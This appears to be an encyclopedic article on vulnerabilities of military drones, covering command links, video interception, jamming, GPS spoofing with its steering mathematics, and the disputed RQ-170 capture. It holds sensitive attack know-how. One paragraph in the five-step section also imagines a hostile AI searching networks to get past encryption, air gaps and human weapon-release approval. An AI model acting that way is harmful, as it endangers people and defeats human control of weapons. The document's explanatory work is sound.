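# Hijacking, spoofing and malware vulnerabilities of military unmanned systems

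## How a military drone is controlled and where it can be attacked

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no crew on board, together with the ground station, radio links and support equipment needed to operate it. Some of these vehicles drive, sail or dive. Those that fly, commonly called drones, range from hand-launched aircraft to ones that weigh more than ten tonnes at take-off. Armed forces use them to watch an area for hours, find targets for other weapons and carry out attacks.

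The pilot of a drone relies on a camera feed to see and a radio link to act, so anyone who can get at the signals or the computers has a way to interfere. Insurgents in Iraq recorded video from American Predator drones, malware infected ground computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and Iran captured an American RQ-170 after, by Iranian accounts, luring it down with false navigation signals. Judging how much control outsiders gained in each case requires some knowledge of how the parts fit together.

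### An order out and a picture back

The MQ-9 Reaper, built by the American company General Atomics, is an armed surveillance aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, it can stay airborne for 27 hours and carry up to eight Hellfire missiles. Two people normally operate it from a ground control station, a set of computers and radios. The pilot sits on the left, and the sensor operator, who runs the cameras and the laser, sits on the right.

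When the pilot moves the stick to turn the aircraft, computers in the ground control station convert the movement into a digital message, which the command link carries to the aircraft. Near the airfield, this link is a direct radio signal from a ground antenna. It works only while nothing blocks the signal, typically out to 70 nautical miles (130 km) according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the manual that Reaper crews must follow.

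Beyond the range of direct radio, commands go by satellite. Land lines carry them to a dish, which sends them up to the satellite, and the satellite relays them to an antenna on the aircraft. A communications satellite that stays above one spot on the equator is about 36,000 km high, so a command takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the picture showing the result takes as long to return. This delay is tolerable in cruise but awkward during takeoff and landing. The traditional solution was to use two crews, which the Air National Guard calls remote split operations in the 162nd Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. One crew near the airfield handles takeoff and landing by direct radio, and another in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite.

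Automatic take-off and landing is changing this. According to Air Combat Command's official fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), a crew in the United States controls the entire mission over long-distance links. Fewer people then have to deploy abroad, but more of the flight depends on the satellite. Handovers still matter for security. An aircraft that one station can pass to another must be able to take orders from both, so the link needs a way to verify which station is entitled to give them.

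On board, a receiver passes the order to the autopilot, the computer and software that keep the aircraft stable and carry out navigation commands. A satellite-navigation receiver gives the autopilot the aircraft's position, calculated from the timing of signals from GPS satellites, while an inertial unit tracks movement by measuring acceleration and rotation. The inertial unit needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time, and GPS corrects them. The Air Force requires all of a Reaper's combined inertial and GPS units to work at take-off, and at least two to work for a mission to continue after a failure. Spare units protect well against a breakdown but less well against a false signal, which can reach all of them at once.

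A turret on the drone carries infrared and daylight cameras and a laser that measures distance and marks targets. A video downlink sends the camera images to the crew, and a return channel reports the drone's speed, height and engine state. Troops on the ground can also receive the images.

The Reaper's stores management system, an onboard computer, handles the weapons and holds target coordinates. In the ground control station, the pilot has a master arm switch and a trigger. Air Force rules require both to stay off until the crew intends to release something, and the pilot must announce every use of the master arm switch. These rules guard against accidental use, but both controls are on the ground, thousands of kilometres from the missile, and their commands have to reach the aircraft as data. The crew also depends on data to see the state of the weapons, and the manual warns that a pilot's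 screens do not distinguish a loaded GBU-12 bomb from certain settings of an empty bomb rack.

Other computers are used between flights. Crews plan routes and prepare the instructions that the aircraft will follow if it loses contact, while technicians test equipment, record faults and install software. The U.S. Air Force (2025), in maintenance rules for one of its commands, gives the ground control station its own tail number, as if it were an aircraft, and gives communication-link equipment a separate status. The contractor Amentum supplies both Reaper maintenance and launch-and-recovery crews around the world, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper that a crew in South Dakota lost to an engine failure in the Middle East region in August 2025. An attacker can therefore target many more people and machines than those at the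 two seats in the ground control station.

### When the link fails

Designers plan for radio links to drop, with or without enemy action. Lost-link behaviour is what a drone does by itself when its command link fails, such as circling or flying home. A Reaper follows a pre-planned route that the Air Force calls the emergency mission. Crews must check the route's status at least once an hour and adjust it for weather, terrain, threats and restricted airspace. On the way home, they delete waypoints as the aircraft passes them, until the whole route lies within radio range of the landing crew. If an attacker only cuts the link, the aircraft therefore follows the route its own crew planned.

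A drone's automatic response to a lost link can contribute to a crash even when no attacker is involved. On 22 August 2023 a Reaper touched down normally at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, and the pilot pulled the throttle lever back to idle. Three seconds later the command link failed. The aircraft's software applied full power and took off again, as designed, to get clear of the ground. Six seconds after lift-off the link came back, and the throttle returned to the pilot's setting, which was still idle. The aircraft lost speed, stalled and hit the runway 33 seconds after it had first touched down, a loss of $21.5 million. In the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the investigator blamed both the lost link and the crew, who should have matched the throttle to the automatic setting or switched off the ground antenna.

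The outgoing and returning channels can also fail separately. In an earlier accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, the crew of a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, lost both channels, switched to the second set of controls and regained only the outgoing channel. With no data coming back, the crew "commanded in the blind", as the investigators put it, and assumed that the aircraft was flying its emergency mission. It was actually following their controls, with the throttle at idle, and it descended into the ground.

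A third accident resembled unintentional jamming. Investigators found that a Reaper rolling down a runway in Kuwait in September 2020 lost its link and swerved after another unit tried to launch a second Reaper on the same frequency, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021).

It is harder to establish how often an enemy has done this on purpose. The United States lost at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of its fleet, in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. An official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) said that some crashed after their communications link failed. Without the number of crashes or the cause of the link failures, this statement is not evidence of successful jamming, let alone hijacking.

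### Cheaper drones, and vehicles on land and at sea

The last Reapers cost about $16 million each, a company spokesman told Good Morning America, while the Air Force puts the price at $30 million to $50 million, depending on sensors and weapons. Most military drones are much smaller and cheaper. The RQ-11 Raven, an American reconnaissance aircraft, weighs four pounds, and the U.S. Army reportedly had close to 4,000 of them by 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

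A quadcopter with an explosive charge can cost a few hundred dollars. One person flies it with a handheld controller and often video goggles, over a direct radio link that reaches perhaps tens of kilometres at best. It needs no satellite relay or second crew. Builders often use commercial parts and free autopilot software, and the links range from strongly encrypted to unprotected. Some builders have replaced the radio with a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone, so there is no radio command link to jam.

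One-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on the target, cost more, commonly tens of thousands of dollars. The basic form of Iran's Shahed-136 uses satellite navigation and inertial sensors to fly a route that its crew loads before launch, and nobody steers it afterwards. It is harder to hijack than a Reaper in one respect, because it has no command link to take over, but false navigation signals can still push it off course. Without a command link, its own side also cannot call it back.

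Hills and buildings block radio signals to ground vehicles more often than to aircraft, but a ground vehicle that loses its link can usually stop. Surface boats can use satellites much as aircraft do. Underwater, radio and satellite-navigation signals fade within a short distance, so a submerged vehicle relies on preloaded instructions, its own sensors and slow messages sent by sound.

### Jamming, spoofing, hijacking and malware

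The simplest attack is eavesdropping. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey of research on drone security, classes it as a passive attack and jamming as an active one. Because an eavesdropper transmits nothing, the crew may never know that someone is listening.

Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Its success depends largely on how powerful the jammer and the legitimate transmitter are and how far each is from the receiver. A signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it has travelled, so the signal from a jammer 10 km from a drone arrives 100 times stronger than that from an equally powerful ground station 100 km away. Directional antennas and signals spread over many frequencies make jamming harder. Satellite-navigation signals are especially easy to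 jam because they come from some 20,000 km up and are very weak on arrival.

Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. A spoofed satellite navigation receiver calculates the wrong position or time, and the autopilot, though still working properly, then steers the drone towards the wrong place.

Hijacking means gaining enough control of a vehicle to decide where it goes or what it does. An attacker can do this by sending their own orders over the command link, which *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists as command injection. Another survey, *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025), describes an attack in which false disconnection messages break the operator's connection and the attacker gains control. Breaking the connection only leaves the drone without an operator. The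 attacker gains control only if the drone then accepts a new controller without proof of identity, a separate step that the survey does not distinguish.

Malware, or hostile software, differs from the radio attacks because it can work from inside trusted equipment. If it controls the right computer in a ground control station, it can send orders authenticated with the correct keys, and even the strongest encryption on the link will not stop them.

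The defences also protect different properties of a link. Secrecy means that outsiders cannot read a message, authenticity means that it came from a holder of the right key and that nobody altered it, and availability means that it gets through when someone needs it. A link can have one of these without the others. An order sent in plain text with a cryptographic proof of origin is authentic but not secret. Encryption without such a proof may hide an order's content but still let an attacker tamper with it. Jamming can silence a link that is both secret and authentic, so encrypting the link is not enough to make a drone safe.

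### Five steps from watching to releasing a weapon

News reports tend to call all of these events drone hacking. The scale below sorts them by how much control the attacker gained.

| Step | What the attacker achieves | What it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Reads video or other data while the drone works normally | A receiver or access to a computer, and data without effective encryption |
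| Disrupting | Blocks or degrades a link, a sensor or a computer | Enough radio power, or malware that stops something working |
| Misleading | Makes the crew or the autopilot act on false information | False signals or data that the equipment accepts |
| Steering | Decides where the vehicle goes | Orders that the autopilot accepts, or false positions precise enough to produce a chosen path |
| Releasing a weapon | Fires or drops a weapon when the attacker chooses | Commands that the weapon circuits accept, past any human approval that the design enforces |

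Success at one step does not imply success at the next, because each depends on different parts. The video downlink runs from the aircraft to the ground, so someone who can watch it still cannot send anything to the aircraft. Jamming requires power but no keys, whereas an order to turn must pass whatever check the command link applies. False GPS signals may change a drone's course without affecting the stores management system. An attacker also does not have to follow the steps in order, since malware in the right computer could allow them to start by steering the drone.

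The scale measures control rather than damage, and the Kanoya crash shows that a few seconds of disruption can destroy an aircraft. On a one-way attack drone, the last two steps nearly merge because the vehicle is the weapon, so whoever steers it is also aiming it.

States, insurgent groups and security researchers carried out the recorded compromises, and most defences are designed against opponents of that sort. A hostile AI, meaning an AI system acting on its own account against human interests, would have different means of attack. Even with network access and strong hacking ability, it would have no transmitter near the battlefield unless it took over someone else's or persuaded people to set one up. But it could search many networks at once for a way into the computers behind the radio. It is an open question which barriers would stop it. These include encrypted links, air gaps (having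 no network connection to the outside) and the requirement that a person approve the release of a weapon.

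## Intercepted drone video

Outsiders have watched video from American, Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian military drones. Of the ways to compromise a drone, this gives an outsider the least control. In the best-known case, insurgents in Iraq intercepted video from Predator drones.

### Why others could receive the Predator's video

In 2002 the US military developed ROVER, the Remotely Operated Video Enhanced Receiver, so that troops could see what a drone or gunship overhead was filming. *ROVER gives joint force new vision* (Weckerlein, 2005) quotes an officer who described it as simply "a laptop with a bunch of antennas and cables". By late 2009 troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had thousands of these terminals, and nearly every type of American combat aircraft could transmit to them, according to *Militants Can Snoop on Most U.S. Planes* (RealClearWorld, 2009), which carried a report from Wired.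 An Air Force officer told Wired that the military had fielded the early units so fast that it left the signal unencrypted.

The aircraft broadcast this signal, so any compatible receiver with a clear line of sight could pick up the video. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, calculates that over flat ground, a Predator at 1,500 metres is in view of receivers up to almost 140 km away, across an area of about 60,000 square kilometres. Low transmitting power gives little protection, because an eavesdropper can compensate with a better antenna.

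Bellovin suspected that the engineers who designed the Predator in the mid-1990s had thought encryption was not worth its drawbacks. Equipment that could encrypt video at full speed was uncommon and would have added weight and cost, and the United States saw no major enemy likely to intercept the video. The aircraft also used a proprietary communications system that did not work readily with common encryption products, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. Once thousands of receivers were in use, any change to the signal required updating all of them.

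Each of those receivers would also need a secret key. The security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in *Intercepting Predator Video* (2009) that managing the keys was the hard part. Pilots work at a few American bases, where keys are fairly easy to guard. The video goes to soldiers of several nationalities, with different security clearances, who move around and use many kinds of terminal. If a key fails to arrive, a soldier under fire loses the picture. Schneier concluded that leaving the video unencrypted was "almost certainly the right decision".

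### The laptops in Iraq

In December 2008 American forces captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held files of drone video. In July 2009 they found more on other militants' laptops, and some officials concluded that groups trained and funded by Iran were regularly intercepting the feeds and sharing them. *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009), a Wall Street Journal story, made this public on 17 December 2009 and named SkyGrabber, a $25.95 program, as one of the tools used to intercept the feeds.

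A senior defence official said there was no evidence that militants had jammed the drones' signals or taken control of an aircraft, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*. Dale Meyerrose, a former chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said "there was no hacking", only the interception of a broadcast. Officials had an obvious interest in playing down the story, but the recorded video found on the laptops fits their account, because it is evidence only that militants watched the feeds.

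James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, reviewed the problem on the orders of Defense Secretary Robert Gates and concluded that the interceptions had revealed a security flaw in the drone fleet, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). An unnamed official told AFP that the problem had been "taken care of", but other officials said the same day that the work was still going on. One of them said at least 600 unmanned vehicles and thousands of ground stations needed upgrades.

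The military had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries could not exploit it. But in a 2005 report, well before the laptops turned up, the CIA judged that one of Saddam Hussein's technicians had probably found and downloaded an unencrypted satellite feed from American drones, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Drone Feeds Hacked By British and American Intelligence* (2016). Schneier's case for leaving the video open is therefore stronger for the 1990s than for the years after 2005.

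### Whether SkyGrabber could do it

Robert Graham, head of Errata Security, accepted that the story might be broadly true but disputed the part about SkyGrabber. Satellite internet providers broadcast thousands of customers' downloads in one signal, and each customer's equipment normally keeps only that customer's data. Graham (2009) explained that SkyGrabber also keeps other customers' data and reassembles it into music, picture and video files. It cannot show live video, and a satellite card in a computer cannot interpret the radio signal that a Predator sends directly to the ground. One of the program's developers also told the Journal that it was designed to capture files other people were downloading.

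Graham offered other explanations. SkyGrabber might have been on the laptops by coincidence, alongside the software that actually intercepted the video, or the insurgents might have stolen a ROVER. Alternatively, someone on the American side might have been relaying drone video as ordinary internet traffic over a commercial satellite. SkyGrabber could then have intercepted it, but so could other programs, which might also have picked up e-mails, passwords and orders in the same traffic.

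His objection is convincing as far as the live feed is concerned. It does not cast doubt on the interceptions, which officials confirmed, and saved files are what SkyGrabber produces. The CIA's finding about a satellite feed also makes the last of his explanations more plausible. Reports at the time disagreed about which signals were intercepted. Bellovin noted that Wired described direct radio signals, while CBS News described satellite ones. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2009) held that nobody on the ground could intercept the satellite signal, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's report. No published evidence settles whether the insurgents saw the pictures in time to act on them or only afterwards.

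### Coordinates on the screen

Kingcope (2009), in *Reading Mission Control Data out of Predator Drone video feeds*, found that the feeds carried mission data as well as video. The security researcher Chris Wysopal, commenting under Schneier's essay, wrote that the data included altitude, latitude and longitude.

Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* shows how useful the data displayed in drone video can be. In 2019 Iran published American drone footage from Iraq to support a claim that it had taken control of several aircraft. Bellingcat found that the video did not support this claim. The footage showed the positions of the drone and its target, which Bellingcat matched to satellite images to identify individual buildings near the city of Haditha. Bellingcat also followed the drone to its forced landing and found, about 150 metres beyond its last displayed position, the crater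 where another aircraft had apparently destroyed the wreck.

Commentators have disagreed about how much harm intercepted video can do. Schneier thought the risk was low because someone peeking at random streams would lack context. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hot Air's *Most U.S. drones openly broadcast "secret" video feeds* (2012), said that reliable, unnoticed access to live Predator video would be a great intelligence success. A stream that includes the target's coordinates supplies much of the context that Schneier thought was missing, though a viewer still has to find the right stream at the right moment.

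In October 2012, more than half of the Predators and Reapers were still transmitting unencrypted video, according to the Wired report quoted in Reason's *Most U.S. Spy Drones Broadcast Unencrypted Video*. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2012) expected encrypting the fleet to take two more years, and Bellingcat also says the work was probably completed in 2014. That was more than five years after the capture of the first laptop.

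### The Ansariya ambush

In September 1997, Israeli naval commandos landed near Ansariya, on the coast of Lebanon, and walked into a bomb ambush in an orchard that killed twelve Israelis. In 2010, Hassan Nasrallah, then leader of the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah, said that intercepted drone video had made the ambush possible, according to Ynetnews' *Nasrallah describes 1997 ambush*.

By his account, Hezbollah received pictures from an Israeli drone surveying the area. *Hezbollah Claims it Hacked Israeli Drone Video Feeds* (2010) quotes him as saying, "We succeeded in analyzing these pictures, and assumed Israel was planning on operating there." He told the press conference, which the Jerusalem Post covered, that his fighters then waited at the spot for a few weeks.

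The Israeli army took Nasrallah's footage seriously, although he had reasons to boast and wanted at the time to shift blame for the murder of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri onto Israel. The army had previously assumed that the ambush happened by chance, according to the Jerusalem Post, but its chief of staff now ordered a new examination. That examination appears to have confirmed the interception, Katz reported in *Hizbullah Used Footage from IDF Drone to Ambush Israeli Commandos*.

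If the account is right, Hezbollah worked out a plan from the stretch of coast a drone was filming, and this was the deadliest known use of intercepted drone video. It required neither live pictures nor any influence over the aircraft. Schneier doubted that militants would use a feed to ambush troops they saw walking past. Hezbollah's method was slower and more practical because the group had weeks to prepare.

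### Israeli video received in Cyprus

The journalist Ronen Bergman told The Intercept that Israel responded by putting considerable effort into encrypting its drone video. Files that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency (NSA) show that encryption did not always protect the video. In a programme code-named Anarchist, the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ used a Royal Air Force site in the Troodos Mountains of Cyprus to collect signals from Israeli drones. Analysts at Menwith Hill in England also gathered more than 20 drone videos in 2008 by intercepting signals between the aircraft and satellites.

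Many of the feeds looked like static because the Israelis had scrambled them with a method similar to that of subscription television. Such systems typically cut each line of the picture at a secret point and swapped the two pieces. Neighbouring lines look alike, so software can try different cuts and keep those that make the lines match, without needing the key. The GCHQ analysts used a free program called AntiSky for this. According to their 2008 manual, single frames were easy to descramble, but descrambling video in near real time took considerable computing power. Computing has become far cheaper since, so this kind of scrambling would protect video even less today.

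The Intercept identified 20 snapshots in the files, including several clearly taken from Israeli drones between February 2009 and June 2010. Many were grainy or showed only sky or landing gear. Even so, the agencies learned which signal belonged to which aircraft, mapped flight paths and saw what appeared to be missiles under the wings of a large Heron TP. One analyst valued the access because it could give early warning of an Israeli strike on Iran. Nothing in The Intercept's account suggests that the agencies interfered with a flight.

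### Small attack drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, unencrypted video is common again, so anyone with a suitable receiver can see what a drone's pilot sees. The reasons are much like those that applied to the Predator. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by its camera, and even a slight delay makes it harder to hit a moving target. Analog television signals have very little delay, according to the Cambridge University page *Israeli UAV descrambling with AntiSky*. The equipment is also cheap.

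Both sides now build receivers for this purpose. Ukraine's Chuika 3.0 has a range of up to 4 km and sounds an alarm as a drone approaches, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops deploy Chuika 3.0 detector to intercept FPV drone feeds* (2025). Its user can then watch the video to work out whose drone it is and where it is going. A newer Ukrainian receiver, the D·Vision SDR, weighs about 290 grams and can show analog video from up to 10 km away, according to the manufacturer's figures in Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops D·Vision SDR RF Analyzer That Intercepts Drone Video* (2026). Defense Mirror's *Russian Firm Develops Device to Intercept Drone Video Signals* (2025) describes a similar Russian device called Ogonyok.

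Intercepted video mainly helps soldiers on the ground by warning them to take cover. It can also reveal how a drone works. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* says that one Ukrainian feed Russians intercepted showed how the drone locks on to a target and continues after losing its signal. The pilot may be in danger too. December1, which makes a larger Ukrainian scanner, says that in one test its device found both an incoming drone and its ground station, and that Ukrainian forces then hit the position, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New Drone Scanner Lets Operators Watch Russian FPV Video Feeds* (November 2026).

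These receivers may not stay useful for long. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video*, the D·Vision can detect digital video from drones made by the Chinese company DJI but cannot decode it, and Russia is moving its cheap Molniya attack drones to digital video. Digital video is not necessarily encrypted, so in some cases a new receiver may be enough to restore the picture. Optical fibre prevents interception more thoroughly because it broadcasts nothing, which also means that a detector can stay silent when a drone is nearby. Fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%*.

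### Why watching gives no control

A Washington Monthly reporter visiting a Ukrainian unit saw soldiers use a Russian drone's intercepted video to follow it and a jammer to bring it down. The soldiers compared the video with their own satellite image and recognised the ravine the drone was crossing. When they jammed the drone, the picture swung wildly from side to side before the screen went grey.

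A video receiver cannot transmit, so interfering with a drone takes separate equipment. A Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that his unit jams drones and for a time also sent some of them a false command that made them disconnect from their pilots and fall. The command worked only because those drones accepted it, whether or not their video was encrypted. According to Schneier, the Predator's command link was encrypted even while its video was not.

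Video and control are not fully separate in every design. StrategyPage reported in 2009 that the fifth version of the ROVER terminal lets a soldier on the ground direct the drone's camera. Such a terminal has to send requests as well as receive video, so the system needs to check who sent them.

Intruders could also get video from the networks that share it after it reaches the ground. December1's scanner can pass intercepted feeds to Vezha, a Ukrainian military platform that streams live drone video, and to the battlefield information system DELTA. An intruder in such a network could watch without an antenna near the front. Whether the intruder could also send orders would depend on how the network connects to the computers that fly the drones.

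## False satellite-navigation signals and the captured RQ-170

An attacker who cannot send orders to a drone may still be able to change its course by falsifying the satellite-navigation signals its autopilot relies on. Encrypting the command link does not protect against this.

An Iranian engineer said false GPS signals brought down the RQ-170 Sentinel, the unarmed American stealth drone that Iran captured in late 2011. His account remains unconfirmed. Six months after the capture, researchers at the University of Texas showed that the method can work against a small civilian drone. By 2026 Lithuania was accusing Russia of using it to push Ukrainian attack drones into NATO countries.

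### How a receiver calculates its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its own repeating code, along with data about its orbit and the time. The receiver compares the incoming code with a stored copy to find how long the signal took to arrive, then multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, so the signal takes roughly 0.07 seconds to arrive. A timing error of one millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

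The receiver's own clock is not that accurate, so every distance it measures contains an error. Leaving out small delays in the atmosphere, the measured distance to satellite *i* is

ρᵢ = |p − sᵢ| + cb

where p is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for all of them.

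GPS satellites are so far away that a drone would receive a signal a million times stronger from a transmitter of equal power 20 km away. To deceive the drone's receiver rather than only jam it, the false signals must also have the right form, which is public for civil GPS.

Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas research, told the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2012 that the engineers who designed GPS in 1973 gave it two kinds of signal. The military later encrypted one and published detailed specifications of the other, the civil signal, to encourage its use. Humphreys compared the civil signal to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but nothing to prevent forgery. Many receivers discard a satellite whose distance disagrees with the rest, which catches a faulty satellite but not a competent forger, who supplies a complete set of consistent signals.

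### Steering by a false position

Suppose a drone is flying north on its planned route when false signals shift its calculated position 10 metres to the east. The autopilot corrects by flying 10 metres west, which brings the calculated position back to the route. The drone is now 10 metres west of the route, but the data it sends to its crew show it on course.

If p is the drone's true position and e is the error that the attacker adds, the drone calculates its position as p̂ = p + e. The autopilot adjusts the flight until p̂ matches the planned position r, so the drone ends up at p = r − e, displaced by the same distance as the error but in the opposite direction. If the attacker holds the error at 10 metres, the drone flies parallel to its route, 10 metres away. To push it a kilometre west, the attacker must add an error of a kilometre east.

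*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) defines a drone as captured once an attacker can eventually bring its estimates of its own position and velocity, p̂ and v̂, to values the attacker chooses, p\* and v\*. The estimates may take time to follow the false signals because a drone combines GPS with other sensors.

Capture in this sense gives the attacker control of the drone's navigation estimates, but not yet of the aircraft itself. To control the aircraft, the attacker also needs to know the drone's true position and where its autopilot is trying to go, because both determine how it will react to a given error.

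Kerns and colleagues also distinguish overt from covert attacks. An overt attacker makes no effort to hide and can impose a large error at once. A covert attacker tries to avoid detection both by the GPS receiver and by the software that combines GPS with the drone's other sensors. Eldosouky, Ferdowsi and Saad (2019), in *Drones in Distress*, express the restriction as

|p − p̂| ≤ e_max

which means that the false position must stay inside a circle around the true one. Sometimes no point in the circle would send the drone in the direction the attacker wants, and the attacker then has to settle for the nearest direction available. Secrecy therefore costs some control.

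The quality of a drone's inertial unit largely determines how much false acceleration an attacker can introduce undetected. Humphreys told the House that the limit might be 0.5 metres per second squared for a small drone and 0.1 for a larger aircraft with a better unit. Over one minute of steady acceleration, the first figure produces an error of 900 metres and the second 180 metres. The better unit helps only if the software checks for discrepancies between the satellite and inertial readings.

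### The Texas tests

On 19 June 2012 the Texas team tried this on a real drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter about 1.5 metres long and weighing 4.5 kg, a type that police forces used. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) gives the distance between the transmitter and the drone as about 620 metres.

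The drone was hovering 15 to 18 metres above the desert when the false signals took over its receiver and indicated that it was rising, so the autopilot descended. At about 3 metres, a safety pilot switched to manual control and prevented a crash.

The false GPS signals made the Hornet Mini descend even though it took its height from an altimeter and did not use the height from GPS. Its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the drone's next position, and the false speed entered through that prediction. To find out whether a drone depends on GPS, a designer therefore has to trace every use of the GPS data, including indirect ones.

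Across its work at White Sands and a rehearsal in the university's football stadium, the team achieved short-term control in all three dimensions. This barely counts as steering on the five-step scale. Shepard and colleagues wrote that making a drone crash was not difficult, "but fine-grained control certainly is". Once the false signals had replaced the true ones, the autopilot could no longer correct its own position, so the attacker had to do so by tracking the drone to within metres. Kerns and colleagues describe a field test in which their rudimentary control of a helicopter drone led to unrecoverable navigation errors and a crash.

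The tests also left out a defence that the drone could have had. Shepard and colleagues said that the Hornet Mini was in its standard configuration, but the manufacturer equipped its products with a mode for flying without GPS. Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reported that this mode was off because the purpose was to test a drone that relied on GPS. The result is good evidence about unprotected civilian drones, but much weaker evidence about a military aircraft with encrypted signals and a better inertial unit.

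Noh, Kwon and colleagues later achieved finer control in *Tractor Beam* (2019), which aimed to lead hostile drones away from places such as airports. In field experiments and simulations with four consumer models, they made the drones move in a chosen direction with errors below 3 degrees in the best case and below 20 in the worst. They criticised the method of Kerns and colleagues because the drone's direction kept changing unpredictably, which would be dangerous near buildings. The four models reacted differently to GPS trouble. One stopped using GPS and did not return to it automatically, so further false signals had no effect. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* tested drones from DJI and Autel in a closed chamber and also found them vulnerable, but concluded that complete control required careful adjustment of the signals in real time.

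### How Iran got the RQ-170

American controllers lost contact with the RQ-170 on 29 November 2011, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). On 4 December Iran said it had shot the aircraft down near its eastern border. Four days later Iranian television showed an almost intact aircraft, as AIN's *Iran Claims Shootdown of Stealthy U.S. Drone* (2011) reported. By then Iranian officials were also crediting an electronic warfare unit.

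The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed drone over western Afghanistan. Pentagon spokesman Captain John Kirby said there was no sign that hostile activity had brought it down, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011).

*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in mid-December, gave the most detailed Iranian version. The unnamed engineer said he was working on the captured aircraft. According to him, Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which left it flying on autopilot, and then sent it false GPS positions so that it landed near Kashmar in north-eastern Iran as if it were at its home base in Afghanistan. He said they did not need to break into the remote-control signals. He also said that the altitudes of the two sites differed by a few metres,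 which damaged the drone's underside on landing, and that banners were used to hide the damage on television.

Parts of this are plausible. Jamming a satellite link is a known technique, and Iran had claimed such abilities before the capture. In September 2011 an Iranian general said that his forces could divert GPS-guided missiles by deception. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that it was "certainly possible" to send a drone on a different course, though not easy. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) similarly concluded that the claim was not implausible but that the feat was much harder than the Iranians made it sound.

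The landing is the least convincing part. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) pointed out that the runway direction, approach path and obstacles have to match as well as the altitude. A drone following the landing procedure for one airfield would probably hit something at another.

In comments to Wired, reproduced in UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran's GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*, Humphreys also called the engineer's explanation of the damage "nonsense". He argued that anyone able to falsify the position so precisely could also have controlled the altitude. His own test a few months later makes this objection look weaker, because the Hornet Mini ignored GPS height. If the RQ-170 also relied on another instrument for height, an attacker might have controlled its horizontal position better than its altitude.

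Distance is a more serious problem for the engineer's account. Air & Space Magazine's *The Drone that Stalked Bin Laden* gives the drone's home runway as Kandahar, roughly 800 km from Kashmar. For the drone to land at Kashmar while its navigation system placed it at Kandahar, the calculated position had to be 800 km wrong. Increasing the error gradually, by 50 metres every second, would have taken more than four hours. A sudden jump would have been quicker, but a good inertial unit drifts by only a kilometre or two an hour, so any software that compared its position with the GPS position would have detected the jump. Even a base just inside Afghanistan would have required an error of about 225 km, the distance from Kashmar to the border. The engineer's account therefore requires either a very long deception or a navigation system that accepted GPS even when it conflicted with the inertial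 unit.

Whether false signals could have made the RQ-170 land also depends on what it was programmed to do when it lost contact. Dawn reported that it was programmed to fly back to the base it had left, in which case false signals could have diverted it on the way. But The Aviationist said it would circle until the link returned or the fuel ran out. A drone programmed only to circle would not have attempted a landing, whatever position its receiver calculated.

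The American account also has gaps. It does not explain how the aircraft got 225 km inside Iran if it had been flying over western Afghanistan, and within days of the capture Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said the drone campaign over Iran would continue. In Fox News's *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?*, a senior official called the engineer's claim "ludicrous" but gave no technical reason. Other officials said the probable cause was a navigation system failure. Government Executive noted that it was unclear how they could know that nobody had hacked the drone. Once the link was lost, successful spoofing and a broken navigation system could look much the same from the ground.

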